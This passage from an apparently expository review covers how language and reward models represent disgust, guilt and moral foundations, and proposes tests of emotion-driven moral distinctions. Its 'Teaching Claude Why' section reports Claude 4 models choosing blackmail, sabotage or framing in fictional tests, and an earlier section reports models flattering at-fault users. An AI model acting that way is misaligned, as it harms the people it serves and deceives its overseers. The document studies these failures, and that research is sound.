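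This information has only a small effect on the verdict. In the eight smallest models, the researchers removed the direction associated with moral words from one layer. The gap on moral pairs fell by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight, and the gap on other pairs fell less or not at all. A gap of 0.8, for example, would fall to between 0.78 and 0.71. The models might recover some of the information from other layers, so its true effect could be larger.

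Liga and colleagues also examined *features*, the patterns that a separate program finds when it breaks a model's activations into simpler parts. Most of the features that had seemed moral responded to the word "morally" itself. They were 70% to 99% as active for descriptive phrases as for moral ones when the descriptive phrases contained the word, such as one calling a harvest "morally" good or bad. Without the word, they were nearly inactive. Someone looking for a "disgust feature" could similarly mistake a feature that responds only to the word "disgusting" for one that represents disgust.

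The moral pairs concern harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty, but not purity, so they don't include cases like the meal of dog meat, where disgust might have a larger role. The results also come only from models with at most 14 billion parameters, which completed sentences rather than answering in a conversation. When the models had to choose between two options instead, removing the ten heads had more effect than removing any of the random sets, but only in about half of the models.

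### Where moral distinctions come from

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in January 2026, does include purity. In it, Yu and colleagues used short descriptions of violations to build a direction for each of the five moral foundations, then tested whether the directions could pick out Reddit posts that people had labeled with the same foundation. They compared seven *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of them that developers had trained further to follow instructions.

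Every foundation was distinguishable in every base model, so the distinctions come from pretraining on ordinary text, not from later training in good behavior. The separation was often modest, with labeled posts differing from the others by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The largest difference was for sanctity, in Qwen2.5-7B, which counts against the idea that models underrate impurity because they can't recognize it. Loyalty had the weakest separation on average, which fits the finding that models underrate disloyalty most. But authority had the strongest, and models underrate violations of authority too, so the strength of a representation is a poor predictor of how much it affects a model's verdicts.

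These representations existed before later training, which changed them differently in each model family. It strengthened the representation of sanctity in Mistral-7B and of care in Llama-3.1-8B, but weakened those of all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. This makes it more plausible that developers' choices contribute to differences in how models judge impurity, although the study compared the models' representations, not their judgments.

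According to Anthropic, Claude's emotion vectors come from pretraining, and later training changed when they become active. For example, it made "broody" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less active. Tagliabue and colleagues likewise found a pain direction in base models.

The representations of morality and emotion may also overlap. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured the angles between directions for six moral foundations in three base models. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, pairs of foundations averaged 0.26 in the main comparison, while matched non-moral concepts averaged 0.013. The foundations therefore share something, which could be morality or emotional charge, since descriptions of betrayal and cruelty are also more upsetting than the neutral sentences used for contrast.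 Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study did not rule out emotional charge.

### Whether verdicts depend on emotion representations

These findings weaken the case for giving a model an explicit emotion variable, because models form representations of common emotional reactions without anyone designing them. Ratings could still record how a particular annotator reacted.

*EthicMind* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence that supports the same conclusion. It describes a dialogue system with one module that analyzes the user's emotions and another that states relevant moral norms. Removing the emotion module mainly made the replies less empathetic, lowering their empathy score from 7.35 to 6.98 in the GPT-4o version, and had less effect on the quality of the ethical guidance. Removing the norms module made the guidance markedly worse. But the underlying language model kept its own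 emotion representations throughout, so the experiment tests only whether an extra module helps.

No published study appears to have removed emotion directions from a model and measured its moral verdicts. The steering experiments with disgust only added the emotion. *Centered Ablation* (2026) removed directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear, but measured the emotion in the stories the models then wrote. *Value Entanglement* intervened on a direction for morality itself. Deleting that direction had no reliable effect, so the researchers reversed it, and models' moral ratings then agreed less with people's. If deleting an emotion direction did not change verdicts, that would therefore be weak evidence that the emotion is irrelevant.

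The link between emotion representations and moral verdicts therefore remains untested, and the existing results fit two explanations. A model might represent that a meal would disgust people and judge it wrong partly for that reason, or it might infer the likely disgust and reach the verdict separately from the same details of the story. Both models would represent what disgusts people, but if further training weakened that representation, only the first would become more lenient toward the family that ate its dog.

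## What reward models learn, and attempts to train in guilt or moral reasons

Training on a reward model's scores could strengthen or weaken a language model's existing emotion representations. Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model too, so it may contain information about people's reactions that is missing from the labels it was trained on.

### What a preference label leaves out

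Suppose a user asks for a retelling of the story about the family that ate its dog. Response A describes the butchering and cooking in detail, while Response B says only that the family ate the dog. Of 100 annotators, 60 choose A because it is more complete, and 40 choose B because A disgusts them. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these choices when A's score is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

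The gap would be the same if the 40 had rejected A for another reason, although each reason calls for a different revision:

| Why 40 annotators reject Response A | What would improve it for them |
|---|---|
| Disgust at the butchering | Leaving out the details |
| Indignation at the family | Saying that the family did wrong |
| Compassion for the dog | Describing the dog with more respect |
| Impatience with a long answer | Making it shorter |

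A developer who sees only the votes can't tell which revision to make. The developer also can't tell whether the 40 want the family punished or just don't want to hear about it.

Some of the 100 may not have had a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that annotators who are unsure still have to give an answer. If 20 annotators prefer A and the other 80 guess, A again gets about 60 votes. The paper recommends adding an "unsure" option and tracking how often people use it.

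Further comparisons can recover some of the information that a single comparison loses. If annotators also judge pairs of responses that differ only in how much butchering they describe, the reward model can learn that such details make annotators less likely to choose a response. It still won't learn whether the details disgust or bore them.

An annotator's mood may also affect the label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the recorded preference as an average over the states that annotators were in:

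P(A preferred to B) = average over states s of P(A preferred to B in state s)

For example, annotators might choose A 70% of the time when calm and 40% of the time when distressed. If they are distressed for a third of the comparisons, they choose A 2/3 × 70% + 1/3 × 40% = 60% of the time overall. The fitted gap is again 0.41, about half of the 0.85 calm annotators would have produced. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't help, because the distress pushes the average in one direction.

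Preference datasets usually contain the prompt, the responses and the choice, often with a time and sometimes with an annotator's identity. They seldom record the annotator's state of mind or what the annotator had read beforehand. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their idea as a hypothesis to test, and the experiments on incidental disgust suggest that passing feelings have a small effect. But some annotators may spend weeks labeling violent or abusive material, a much longer exposure than the few minutes a participant spends at a filthy desk in a disgust experiment.

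### What reward models score highest and lowest

Researchers can read a reward model's scores directly, without training another model on them. Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2.

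A small Gemma-based model gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE". Many of its lowest-scoring words concerned violence, and it gave "killers", "massacres", "rapist" and "prostitutes" the same score, −9.31. People feel very differently about these words, but the score records only that each is a bad answer to this question. Many people would feel indignation at a rapist, whereas prostitutes might arouse disgust in one person and compassion in another.

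A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highly, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" was also close to the bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest that this is because words for minority groups appear unusually often in responses that annotators reject as unsafe. Annotators who reject insults to gay people out of indignation could therefore lower the word's score. Disgust has contributed to the condemnation of gay people, and annotators who feel it could lower the score too, so the score alone doesn't show which reaction produced it.

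The researchers also compared the models' rankings with those from a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices about which of two things they ranked higher. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between models and people, and 0.55 between one reward model and another. People ranked "human sexual activity" 45th out of more than 7,000 items, while the models' average rank for it was 5,913th. The website's users aren't a representative sample, and ranking things is different from judging conduct. Still, the gap suggests that training for harmlessness may push a model far from people's ordinary evaluations of a subject that often involves disgust.

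Agreement was weaker at the negative end, with a correlation of 0.08 among the 100 items that people ranked lowest, compared with 0.19 among the 100 they ranked highest. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators only which response is better, never which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. If so, the usual procedure provides the least information about what people condemn.

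### What comes from pretraining

Some of these differences between reward models come from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) sorted words using dictionaries compiled by psychologists, then tested the words as answers to 54 questions about the best or worst thing ever. On the questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

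The result for sanctity is hard to interpret. If the Gemma-based models valued sanctity more, they should have ranked its words lower as answers to questions about the worst thing. They ranked them higher there too, so they may rank such words higher whatever the question. The result for care did reverse on those questions, as we would expect from a real difference in values.

The clearest difference was that Llama-based reward models favored words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based ones favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models, before any training on preferences.

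To test whether preference data would remove the gap, the researchers trained their own Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then a gap remained between models built on Alibaba's Qwen and the others. Two developers who start from different base models could therefore use the same annotators and questions and still get reward models with different values.

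These experiments didn't measure disgust or guilt, but the same mechanism could partly make up for what the labels leave out. A reward model that starts with information about what revolts people can use it to interpret the annotators' choices. But this information describes human reactions in general, is drawn from text, and differs between base models. It can't include what a particular group of annotators felt.

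A reward model that starts from a pretrained model may still not use its moral knowledge. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the winning and losing responses in a random share of comparisons. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between better and worse responses for a small model, while a larger model required about 33%. With half the labels swapped, the choices contained no information, and the model tended to score longer responses higher rather than use moral knowledge.

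### Eliciting moral verdicts without human labels

If pretraining already supplies most of what a model needs to judge conduct, it should be possible to get good verdicts from a model without showing it any human ones. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried this with four open models, using a method called Internal Coherence Maximization:

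1. The method gives a few cases random labels, such as "true" or "false" for the claim that it is polite to quit a job without notice.
2. It proposes a label for another case, or a new label for an old one.
3. It checks how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and whether any labels contradict one another.
4. It usually keeps changes that improve the overall result, and repeats the process.

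The resulting labels agreed with human judgments at least 81% of the time for every model on a sample of 2,024 cases from Delphi's training data. One small Llama model's score on everyday moral cases from the ETHICS benchmark rose from 65% with a plain question to 86%. Its score rose only from 52% to 60% on cases that required comparing how pleasant two outcomes were.

Alizadeh and colleagues then trained a reward model on about 199,000 cases labeled by this process. It agreed with held-out human judgments 71% to 75% of the time, close to the result for a reward model trained on human labels. So a model can learn to reproduce many common verdicts without emotion ratings or even human verdicts as training labels. However, the pretraining text contained a great many human opinions, possibly including some of the test cases.

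The disagreements matter more to the question of emotion, but the study doesn't sort them by what people felt. The method favors labels that are consistent with one another. If people regularly condemn harmless acts that disgust them, the model may learn that pattern. But an isolated reaction, such as accepting the burial of a dog but condemning its use as food, could be treated as an inconsistency.

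### Flattery and the willingness to repair a quarrel

Guilt is unpleasant, so a response that makes users feel guilty may get a poor rating even when it is right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on how flattering advice affects people. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

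On 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole" where the forum had blamed the poster, 11 language models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. In two experiments, people imagined being at fault in a similar conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In a third, people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how approval changed their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with disapproval.

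| Experiment | Participants | "I was in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The reductions in willingness to repair were 28%, 21% and 10%. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, in which 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source clearly affected willingness to repair.

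Yet people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same source again. Training a model on such ratings rewards it for making people less likely to apologize. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that annotators were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. Some training data therefore already contains this bias.

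Cheng and colleagues report no measure of guilt, so flattery may have worked in another way, such as by changing people's beliefs about who was at fault. An apology would then seem unnecessary whatever they felt. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person less often, and guilt is hard to feel without thinking about whoever was hurt. The experiments had no neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people more willing to apologize, rather than from flattery making them less willing.

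The results give a reason to distrust user satisfaction as a measure of moral advice. If flattery does reduce guilt, collecting emotion ratings wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. A developer who rewarded replies that left users feeling good would make it worse. The ratings would help only if the developer treated some unpleasant feelings as appropriate.

### A guilt penalty for artificial agents

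Designers can put an emotion term into the reward instead of hoping that preferences convey the right emotions. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) took the size of such a term from an earlier experiment on 40 people. Participants chose between a guaranteed payoff and a lottery. In some rounds they chose only for themselves, in others they chose for themselves and a partner, and in others the partner chose for both. Every few rounds, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

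Mehta and Shah estimated guilt as the extra drop in happiness when a partner lost because of the participant's choice, compared with when the partner lost because of the partner's own choice. The result was 1.118 points. They used it as the weight w in the reward of a simulated agent that had chosen the lottery:

reward = (own payoff − w × shortfall) / 30

The shortfall is how far the partner's payoff falls below the lottery's average payoff, or zero if it doesn't. Dividing it by 30 only changes the scale.

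Suppose the lottery pays 30 or 0 with equal probability, so its average is 15. When the partner gets 0, the shortfall is 15 and the penalty is 1.118 × 15, or about 16.8. This happens half the time, so the penalty averages 8.4 and the lottery is worth 15 − 8.4 = 6.6 to the agent. The agent should therefore accept any certain payoff above 6.6, whereas an agent without the penalty should accept only certain payoffs above 15.

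Mehta and Shah trained agents with four different weights for 20,000 episodes each, then recorded how often the agents chose the certain payoff. People deciding for themselves and a partner had chosen it 48.4% of the time.

| Weight | Certain payoff needed to beat the example lottery | How often agents chose the certain payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 15 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 15.0% |
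| 1 | 7.5 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 (from the human data) | 6.6 | 45.9% |

The agents with the human-derived weight behaved most like people. Mehta and Shah conclude that measuring the size of a moral signal works better than choosing it by hand, but the evidence is weak. The estimated weight of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with anything from about −13 to 16, including no guilt. The weight also depends on the happiness scale. If people had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same reactions would have given a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would probably have behaved much like selfish ones.

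The researchers tried no weight above 1.118, so a weight of 1.3 might have matched people even better. They also ran each condition only once, so the difference between 39.8% and 45.9% might not recur in another run. Some participants may also have chosen the certain payoff because they disliked risk, not because of guilt.

The experiment shows that a penalty for a partner's losses can make agents more careful, at least in a simple game, but not that they need guilt for this. The penalty would have the same effect whatever its designers called it. In Albarracin and colleagues' study, agents with no term for guilt cooperated when they gave weight to their partner's points.

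Whether such a penalty models guilt depends on what an emotion is. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) treats emotions as assessments of how much better or worse a situation has become than the individual expected. An agent that unexpectedly loses reward would meet part of this description, and Broekens calls the corresponding state distress. But he thinks guilt also requires recognizing others, imagining oneself in their place and realizing that one is responsible for harming them. Mehta and Shah's agents receive only the three possible payoffs and a signal indicating whose turn it is to choose. Their reward includes an explicit emotion variable, but they have little that resembles guilt in a person.

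### When guilt can survive among selfish agents

An agent that feels guilty can be exploited by one that doesn't. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) studies this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some of the simulated agents feel guilty after defecting, which lowers their payoff, and then switch to cooperation. One type does this regardless of what its partner feels, while another does it only if its partner also feels guilty, and checking for that lowers its payoff further.

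Suppose that the payoffs are the same as in Albarracin and colleagues' game (3 points each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 against 0 when only one defects). A game lasts ten rounds, guilt costs 2 points, and both players start by defecting:

- An agent with unconditional guilt meets a defector that never feels guilty. The agent gets 1 point, pays 2 for guilt and then cooperates for nine rounds without reward. It ends with −1 and the defector with 46.
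- An agent that feels guilt only when its partner does meets the same defector. It keeps defecting, so both get 10 points, minus the agent's cost of checking.
- Two agents that both feel guilty defect once and then cooperate. Each gets 1 − 2 + 27 = 26, minus any cost of checking.

In the simulations, agents tend to copy strategies that earn more. Pereira and colleagues had earlier modeled agents who could all meet one another, and found that guilt survives only if it depends on the partner's guilt. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that even unconditional guilt can survive when agents interact only with their neighbors in a network, because guilty agents can form clusters and mostly meet one another.

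These models explain when guilt benefits the agent that has it. Developers can train an AI agent to make amends even when it loses points by doing so, so its guilt doesn't have to survive competition in the same way. But if the agent offers compensation whenever someone accuses it of harm, users or other agents could still exploit it by making false accusations. To be useful, artificial guilt would have to depend on whether the agent had actually done wrong.

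### Teaching reasons instead of emotions

The other approach is to teach a model why an act is wrong. Anthropic tried this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

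They began with about 10,000 examples in which an AI assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. Training on these helped only a little. They then produced new examples with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in these examples, but more often discussed its ethical reasons. In a separate set, the AI faced no temptation. A user asked for advice about an ethical problem, and the assistant gave a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act.

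| Training examples | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behavior, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behavior with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The advice set was much smaller and much less like the tests, yet it worked as well as the largest set of temptations. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated check for misbehavior, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than refusing one kind of temptation.

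Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected the examples of good behavior using scores from Anthropic's own preference model than when they asked a language model to check that the assistant had behaved well. They think the preference model poorly captured what good behavior looked like in these situations. Better explanations improved the trained model's behavior, but selecting examples by a single score for each response did not.

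It is less certain that the ethical reasons caused the difference, because the extra instructions also told the assistant to be honest and to defer to people, and the final rewrite could have improved the advice in several ways. A stricter comparison would keep the same decisions and tone but replace the ethical reasons with irrelevant ones of equal length.

After training on the advice, the model's explanations for rejecting blackmail cited privacy, manipulation and the company's right to make the decision. A rationalist like May would expect such reasons to be enough. The training had no explicit emotion variable, so a model doesn't need such a variable to behave well in these tests. But Claude Sonnet 4 had probably formed emotion representations during pretraining, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had, and text about betrayal or threats could activate them. The study didn't measure whether teaching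 reasons changed these representations, so it can't show that the model behaves well without them.

Kutasov and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 stories whose characters showed good "mental health", for example by managing self-criticism or staying even-tempered in a difficult conversation. Many stories described how the character worked through its feelings. Adding these stories to other training documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although the stories weren't about blackmail or anything like it. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content was responsible, because any stories about kind and ethical AI might have had the same effect.

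If the emotional content helped, it may have done so by making the model calmer, since steering toward "calm" also reduced blackmail. The stories encourage almost the opposite of guilt, since their characters learn to keep self-criticism under control. Researchers could test the role of emotion by writing two versions of each story, with the same events and decisions but with the descriptions of feelings removed from one. They could then train one model on each set and compare the models' behavior and emotion representations.

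Guilt also matters after someone has done harm, but neither approach tested this role. Mehta and Shah's agents have no way to compensate a partner who loses, and Anthropic's tests measure whether a model commits the misdeed, not whether it later admits to it. Training on ratings could discourage admissions, because a user may rate an agent lower if it confesses to deleting files than if the mistake goes unnoticed.

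## How to test whether a reward model misses emotion-driven distinctions

An *emotion-driven distinction* is a difference between two human verdicts caused by the emotions the cases arouse rather than by harm, intent or rights. No published study appears to have directly tested whether reward models reproduce such distinctions.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) came closest to testing this in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. They tested 27 models on pairs of texts from datasets about safety, stereotypes and morality. Some of the moral pairs were short stories with two endings. In one, Jerry is late for work and can't find his toothbrush. He either buys a new one, and a coworker compliments him on his teeth, or uses his partner's, and she throws him out. The five reward models they studied in most detail preferred the better ending in 88% to 95% of such stories. But Jerry's bad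 ending is more disgusting, more inconsiderate and worse for him, so a model could choose correctly for any of these reasons.

Their results on stereotypes show how an average can mislead. One reward model scored −0.04 overall, where 0 means no preference, because opposite tendencies nearly canceled out. It favored stereotypes about gender (−0.56) and profession (−0.32) but rejected those about race (0.29) and religion (0.42). An average over many moral cases could hide insensitivity to disgust in the same way.

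### Varying harm and disgust separately

Suppose a car kills a dog outside a family's house. The dog is either the family's own or belongs to the neighbors, who search for it for weeks because the family never tells them. The family either buries the body or cooks and eats it. These choices give four versions of one story, in which harm and disgust vary separately. A test could then go as follows:

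1. Researchers write about 40 stories, each in four versions.
2. One group of people rates every version for disgust, anger and sadness, and also for harm, intent, violated rights and oddness. The researchers drop stories in which the disgusting version differs too much in anything except disgust, using a limit they set in advance.
3. A second group rates how wrong each act is, from 1 to 7. Each person reads only one version of a story, so nobody compares the versions directly.
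4. The reward model receives each story with the question of whether the family did wrong. It scores two answers that differ only in their verdict, and the researchers subtract the score for "not wrong" from the score for "wrong".
5. The researchers compare the effects of harm and disgust on people's verdicts with their effects on the model's score differences.

Taking a difference in step 4 matters because a reward model may give low scores to any text about something disgusting. Both answers follow the same story, so that tendency cancels out.

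*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) shows how to produce enough stories. GPT-4 filled in templates to make 50 dilemmas, each in eight versions. One group of people rated how good or bad the outcomes were, and another judged the acts. The second group saw only mild harms, because severe harm can overshadow everything else. A test of disgust should also use mild harms, for example by having the neighbors lose a dog rather than a child.

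It would be cheaper to have the same people rate the acts and make the moral judgments. *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts* did this for 20 violations, including cooking and eating one's pet dog, using people's ratings of harmfulness and grossness to predict their moral judgments. But rating how gross an act is may lead someone to give grossness more weight when judging it. In the punishment game described earlier, asking people about their feelings roughly doubled the odds that they would punish.

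Researchers should also ask both how disgusting an act is and how disgusted the person feels, because people can call a meal disgusting without feeling disgusted. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* (Gray, MacCormack and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction between appraisals of an act and gut feelings.

Indignation and guilt are harder to vary on their own. Researchers could vary indignation by describing the victim's reaction more vividly while keeping the act and the loss fixed. Making the culprit nastier would not isolate indignation, because *Beyond Purity* found that information about bad character arouses disgust, while anger responds to the act and its consequences. For guilt, the story could have the user ask whether to apologize to someone they have hurt. Making the victim a close friend would increase guilt, but people may also owe more to a friend. Disgust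 is the best emotion to start with because it is the easiest to separate from harm, intent and rights.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each is an average rating of wrongness from 1 to 7.

| Version | Harm | Disgust | People | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The family buries its own dog | Low | Low | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The family eats its own dog | Low | High | 3.9 | 2.1 |
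| The family secretly buries the neighbors' dog | High | Low | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| The family secretly eats the neighbors' dog | High | High | 6.2 | 5.9 |

A reward model doesn't produce ratings from 1 to 7, so its score differences must be converted for the last column. Suppose the differences from step 4 were −3.0, −1.8, 4.8 and 5.8. The researchers find the straight line that makes the two burials match people's ratings, which is 3 + 0.5 × difference, and apply it to all four versions. This conversion guarantees an exact match on the burials, so only the meals test the model. Further stories with moderate harm would show whether a straight line is suitable.

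When harm is low, the model misses most of the effect of disgust, even though its ratings correlate with people's at about 0.92. Eating the dog instead of burying it adds 2.4 points to people's ratings (3.9 − 1.5) but only 0.6 to the model's (2.1 − 1.5), a quarter as much. When harm is high, it adds 0.8 points to people's ratings and 0.5 to the model's. People's ratings are already near the top of the scale there, so disgust can't raise them much.

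The correlation is high because 75% of the variation in people's four averages comes from harm, while 20% comes from disgust and 5% from the way the two combine. A model that responded only to harm would still have a correlation of √0.75, or 0.87, with people. The gap would be even harder to see in an ordinary test set, because few of its cases are disgusting. If 90 of 100 cases were like the burials and 10 were like the meals, split evenly between low and high harm, the same model's correlation would rise to 0.98.

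A correlation over four averages is also imprecise. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared people with models on four versions of a story about whistleblowing. For one kind of motive, the uncertainty interval for the correlation covered most of the range from −1 to 1, so the study relied on differences between versions instead.

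Comparing ratings of two versions of a scenario can reveal errors that testing only one would miss. Schröder and colleagues asked about someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, then changed the last words to "food for their children". People's average rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while the model's rose from 3.70 to 3.81.

### When a gap counts as a missed distinction

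A reward model can miss an emotion-driven distinction only if people make that distinction. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2025) varied harm and disgust separately in an experiment with 196 people. In the scenario, Jordan goes to a crowded festival while ill. The illness is either highly contagious or harmless to others, and Jordan either looks normal or has oozing boils. A pilot study had confirmed that people saw the contagious versions as more harmful and the versions with boils as more disgusting. Participants rated how much Jordan's behavior was a moral issue. Harm accounted for 34% of the variation in their ratings and disgust for 0.2%, an effect of disgust so small that it could easily be due to chance.

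A reward model that ignored Jordan's boils would therefore match people's judgments. The result may not apply to the dog, because the boils make Jordan's body disgusting, not Jordan's actions. But it shows that researchers need to establish whether a detail changes people's judgments before they test whether it changes the model's.

Researchers also need evidence that the effect comes from emotion. Strohminger points out that an emotion may accompany a verdict without influencing it, so high disgust ratings for the meals are not enough. Researchers could give ginger to some people in the second group, as in the experiment described earlier, and check whether their condemnation of the meals falls while their verdicts on the burials stay the same.

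For the model, the main measure is the *recovery ratio*, its disgust effect divided by people's. In the example it is 0.6/2.4 = 0.25 when harm is low. Researchers could adopt the margin that Liga and colleagues fixed in advance for their ratios, from 0.8 to 1.25:

- If the whole 95% interval around the ratio is below 0.8, the model underweights the distinction.
- If the whole interval is between 0.8 and 1.25, the model reproduces it.
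- If the whole interval is above 1.25, the model exaggerates it.
- Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

The ratio for harm should be near 1 in stories the researchers didn't use for the conversion. If the model underweighted harm as much as disgust, the problem would not be specific to emotion.

Adding stories improves the precision of the estimate more than adding raters. Suppose 30 people rate each version of a story, their ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the disgust effect varies between stories with a standard deviation of 1.5. With 40 stories, the 95% interval around an average effect of 2.4 points is about ±0.5. Using 80 stories narrows the interval to ±0.35, while doubling the raters barely changes it.

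Researchers should also check whether the model's disgust effect is large in the same stories as people's. Human disagreement limits how high this correlation can be. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) shows how to estimate the limit:

1. Split the people at random into two halves, calculate the effect for each story in each half, and correlate the two sets of effects. Repeat this many times and average the results. Suppose the average is r = 0.6.
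2. Estimate the reliability of the full group as 2r/(1 + r), which is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75.
3. Take the square root, 0.87. A perfect prediction would reach about this correlation with the observed human effects.

A model with a correlation of 0.70 would then reach 80% of the limit. If retraining the same reward model changes its scores, the limit is lower. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments* (2026) multiplies the two reliabilities before taking the square root. If the model's reliability were 0.8, the limit would be √(0.75 × 0.8), or 0.77.

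The researchers have to calculate this limit for the disgust effects, not the verdicts. Verdicts look very reliable because people agree closely that serious harm is worse than none, but subtraction removes that agreement. The researchers also need the recovery ratio, because a model could rank the stories perfectly by disgust effect while predicting each effect at a quarter of its actual size.

Some of the variation may come from people answering inconsistently rather than disagreeing with each other. In an example from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, one annotator rated the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100. Asking some people about the same story twice, a week apart, would show how much of the variation comes from inconsistency.

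### Adding emotion ratings

A second test would measure whether an explicit emotion variable improves a reward model. Researchers would train two copies on the same human choices and have one also learn to predict the annotators' emotion ratings. They would then test both on a kind of case absent from training, such as food taboos, and on the verdicts of individual people. A third copy, trained with shuffled emotion ratings, would show whether any extra training target helps. A fourth, trained with ratings of oddness, would show whether the benefit is specific to emotion.

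Average emotion ratings may add little to the test when models can already predict them. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), models predicted how images would make people feel. Human disagreement limits how closely any model can match people's ratings. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, reached at least 98% of that limit for disgust, but only 56% to 68% for arousal, or how strongly an image stirs people. If the same holds for stories, arousal ratings would be more useful than disgust ratings.

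Individual ratings are more promising, since an average of 3.9 could mean that everyone finds the meal mildly wrong or that people are sharply divided. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a reward function that gives each annotator a weight for each of six moral foundations, including purity. The function multiplies each weight by the response's value on that foundation and adds the results. Ines, the imaginary judge who is easily disgusted, would have a larger purity weight than Tom.

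A fair test would compare emotion ratings with weights learned from each person's earlier choices. Otherwise the ratings might help only because they identify who is judging.

### Removing emotion directions

Researchers could also find a direction for disgust in the reward model's activations, remove it and score the stories again. They should find the direction using texts without moral judgments, such as descriptions of spoiled food, so that it doesn't also include condemnation.

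In the example, removing the direction might reduce the model's disgust effect from 0.6 to 0.1 points but its harm effect only from 3.9 to 3.8. That would be good evidence that the model's verdict on the meal depends on its representation of disgust. If both effects fell by the same percentage, the direction would more likely represent badness in general. For comparison, the researchers should remove random directions and a direction for another unpleasant emotion, such as sadness.

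They also need nonmoral verdicts. *Value Entanglement* had models rate the same sentences for the morality of the act and for grammar. Removing disgust should not change the grammar ratings, and a drop in both would suggest the procedure had damaged the model. Small changes may also be noise. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored the same texts with a different batch size, 2% to 20% of the choices changed in one dataset where the scores were very close.

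If removing the direction has no effect, the model may still have used it but have other ways of reaching the same verdict. Researchers could then swap the direction's activity between the meal story and the burial story and check whether the verdicts move toward each other.

### Training a model with the new rewards

An emotion-trained reward model matters in practice only if it changes the model that developers train with it. According to Christian and colleagues, training on a reward approximates this rule:

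new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

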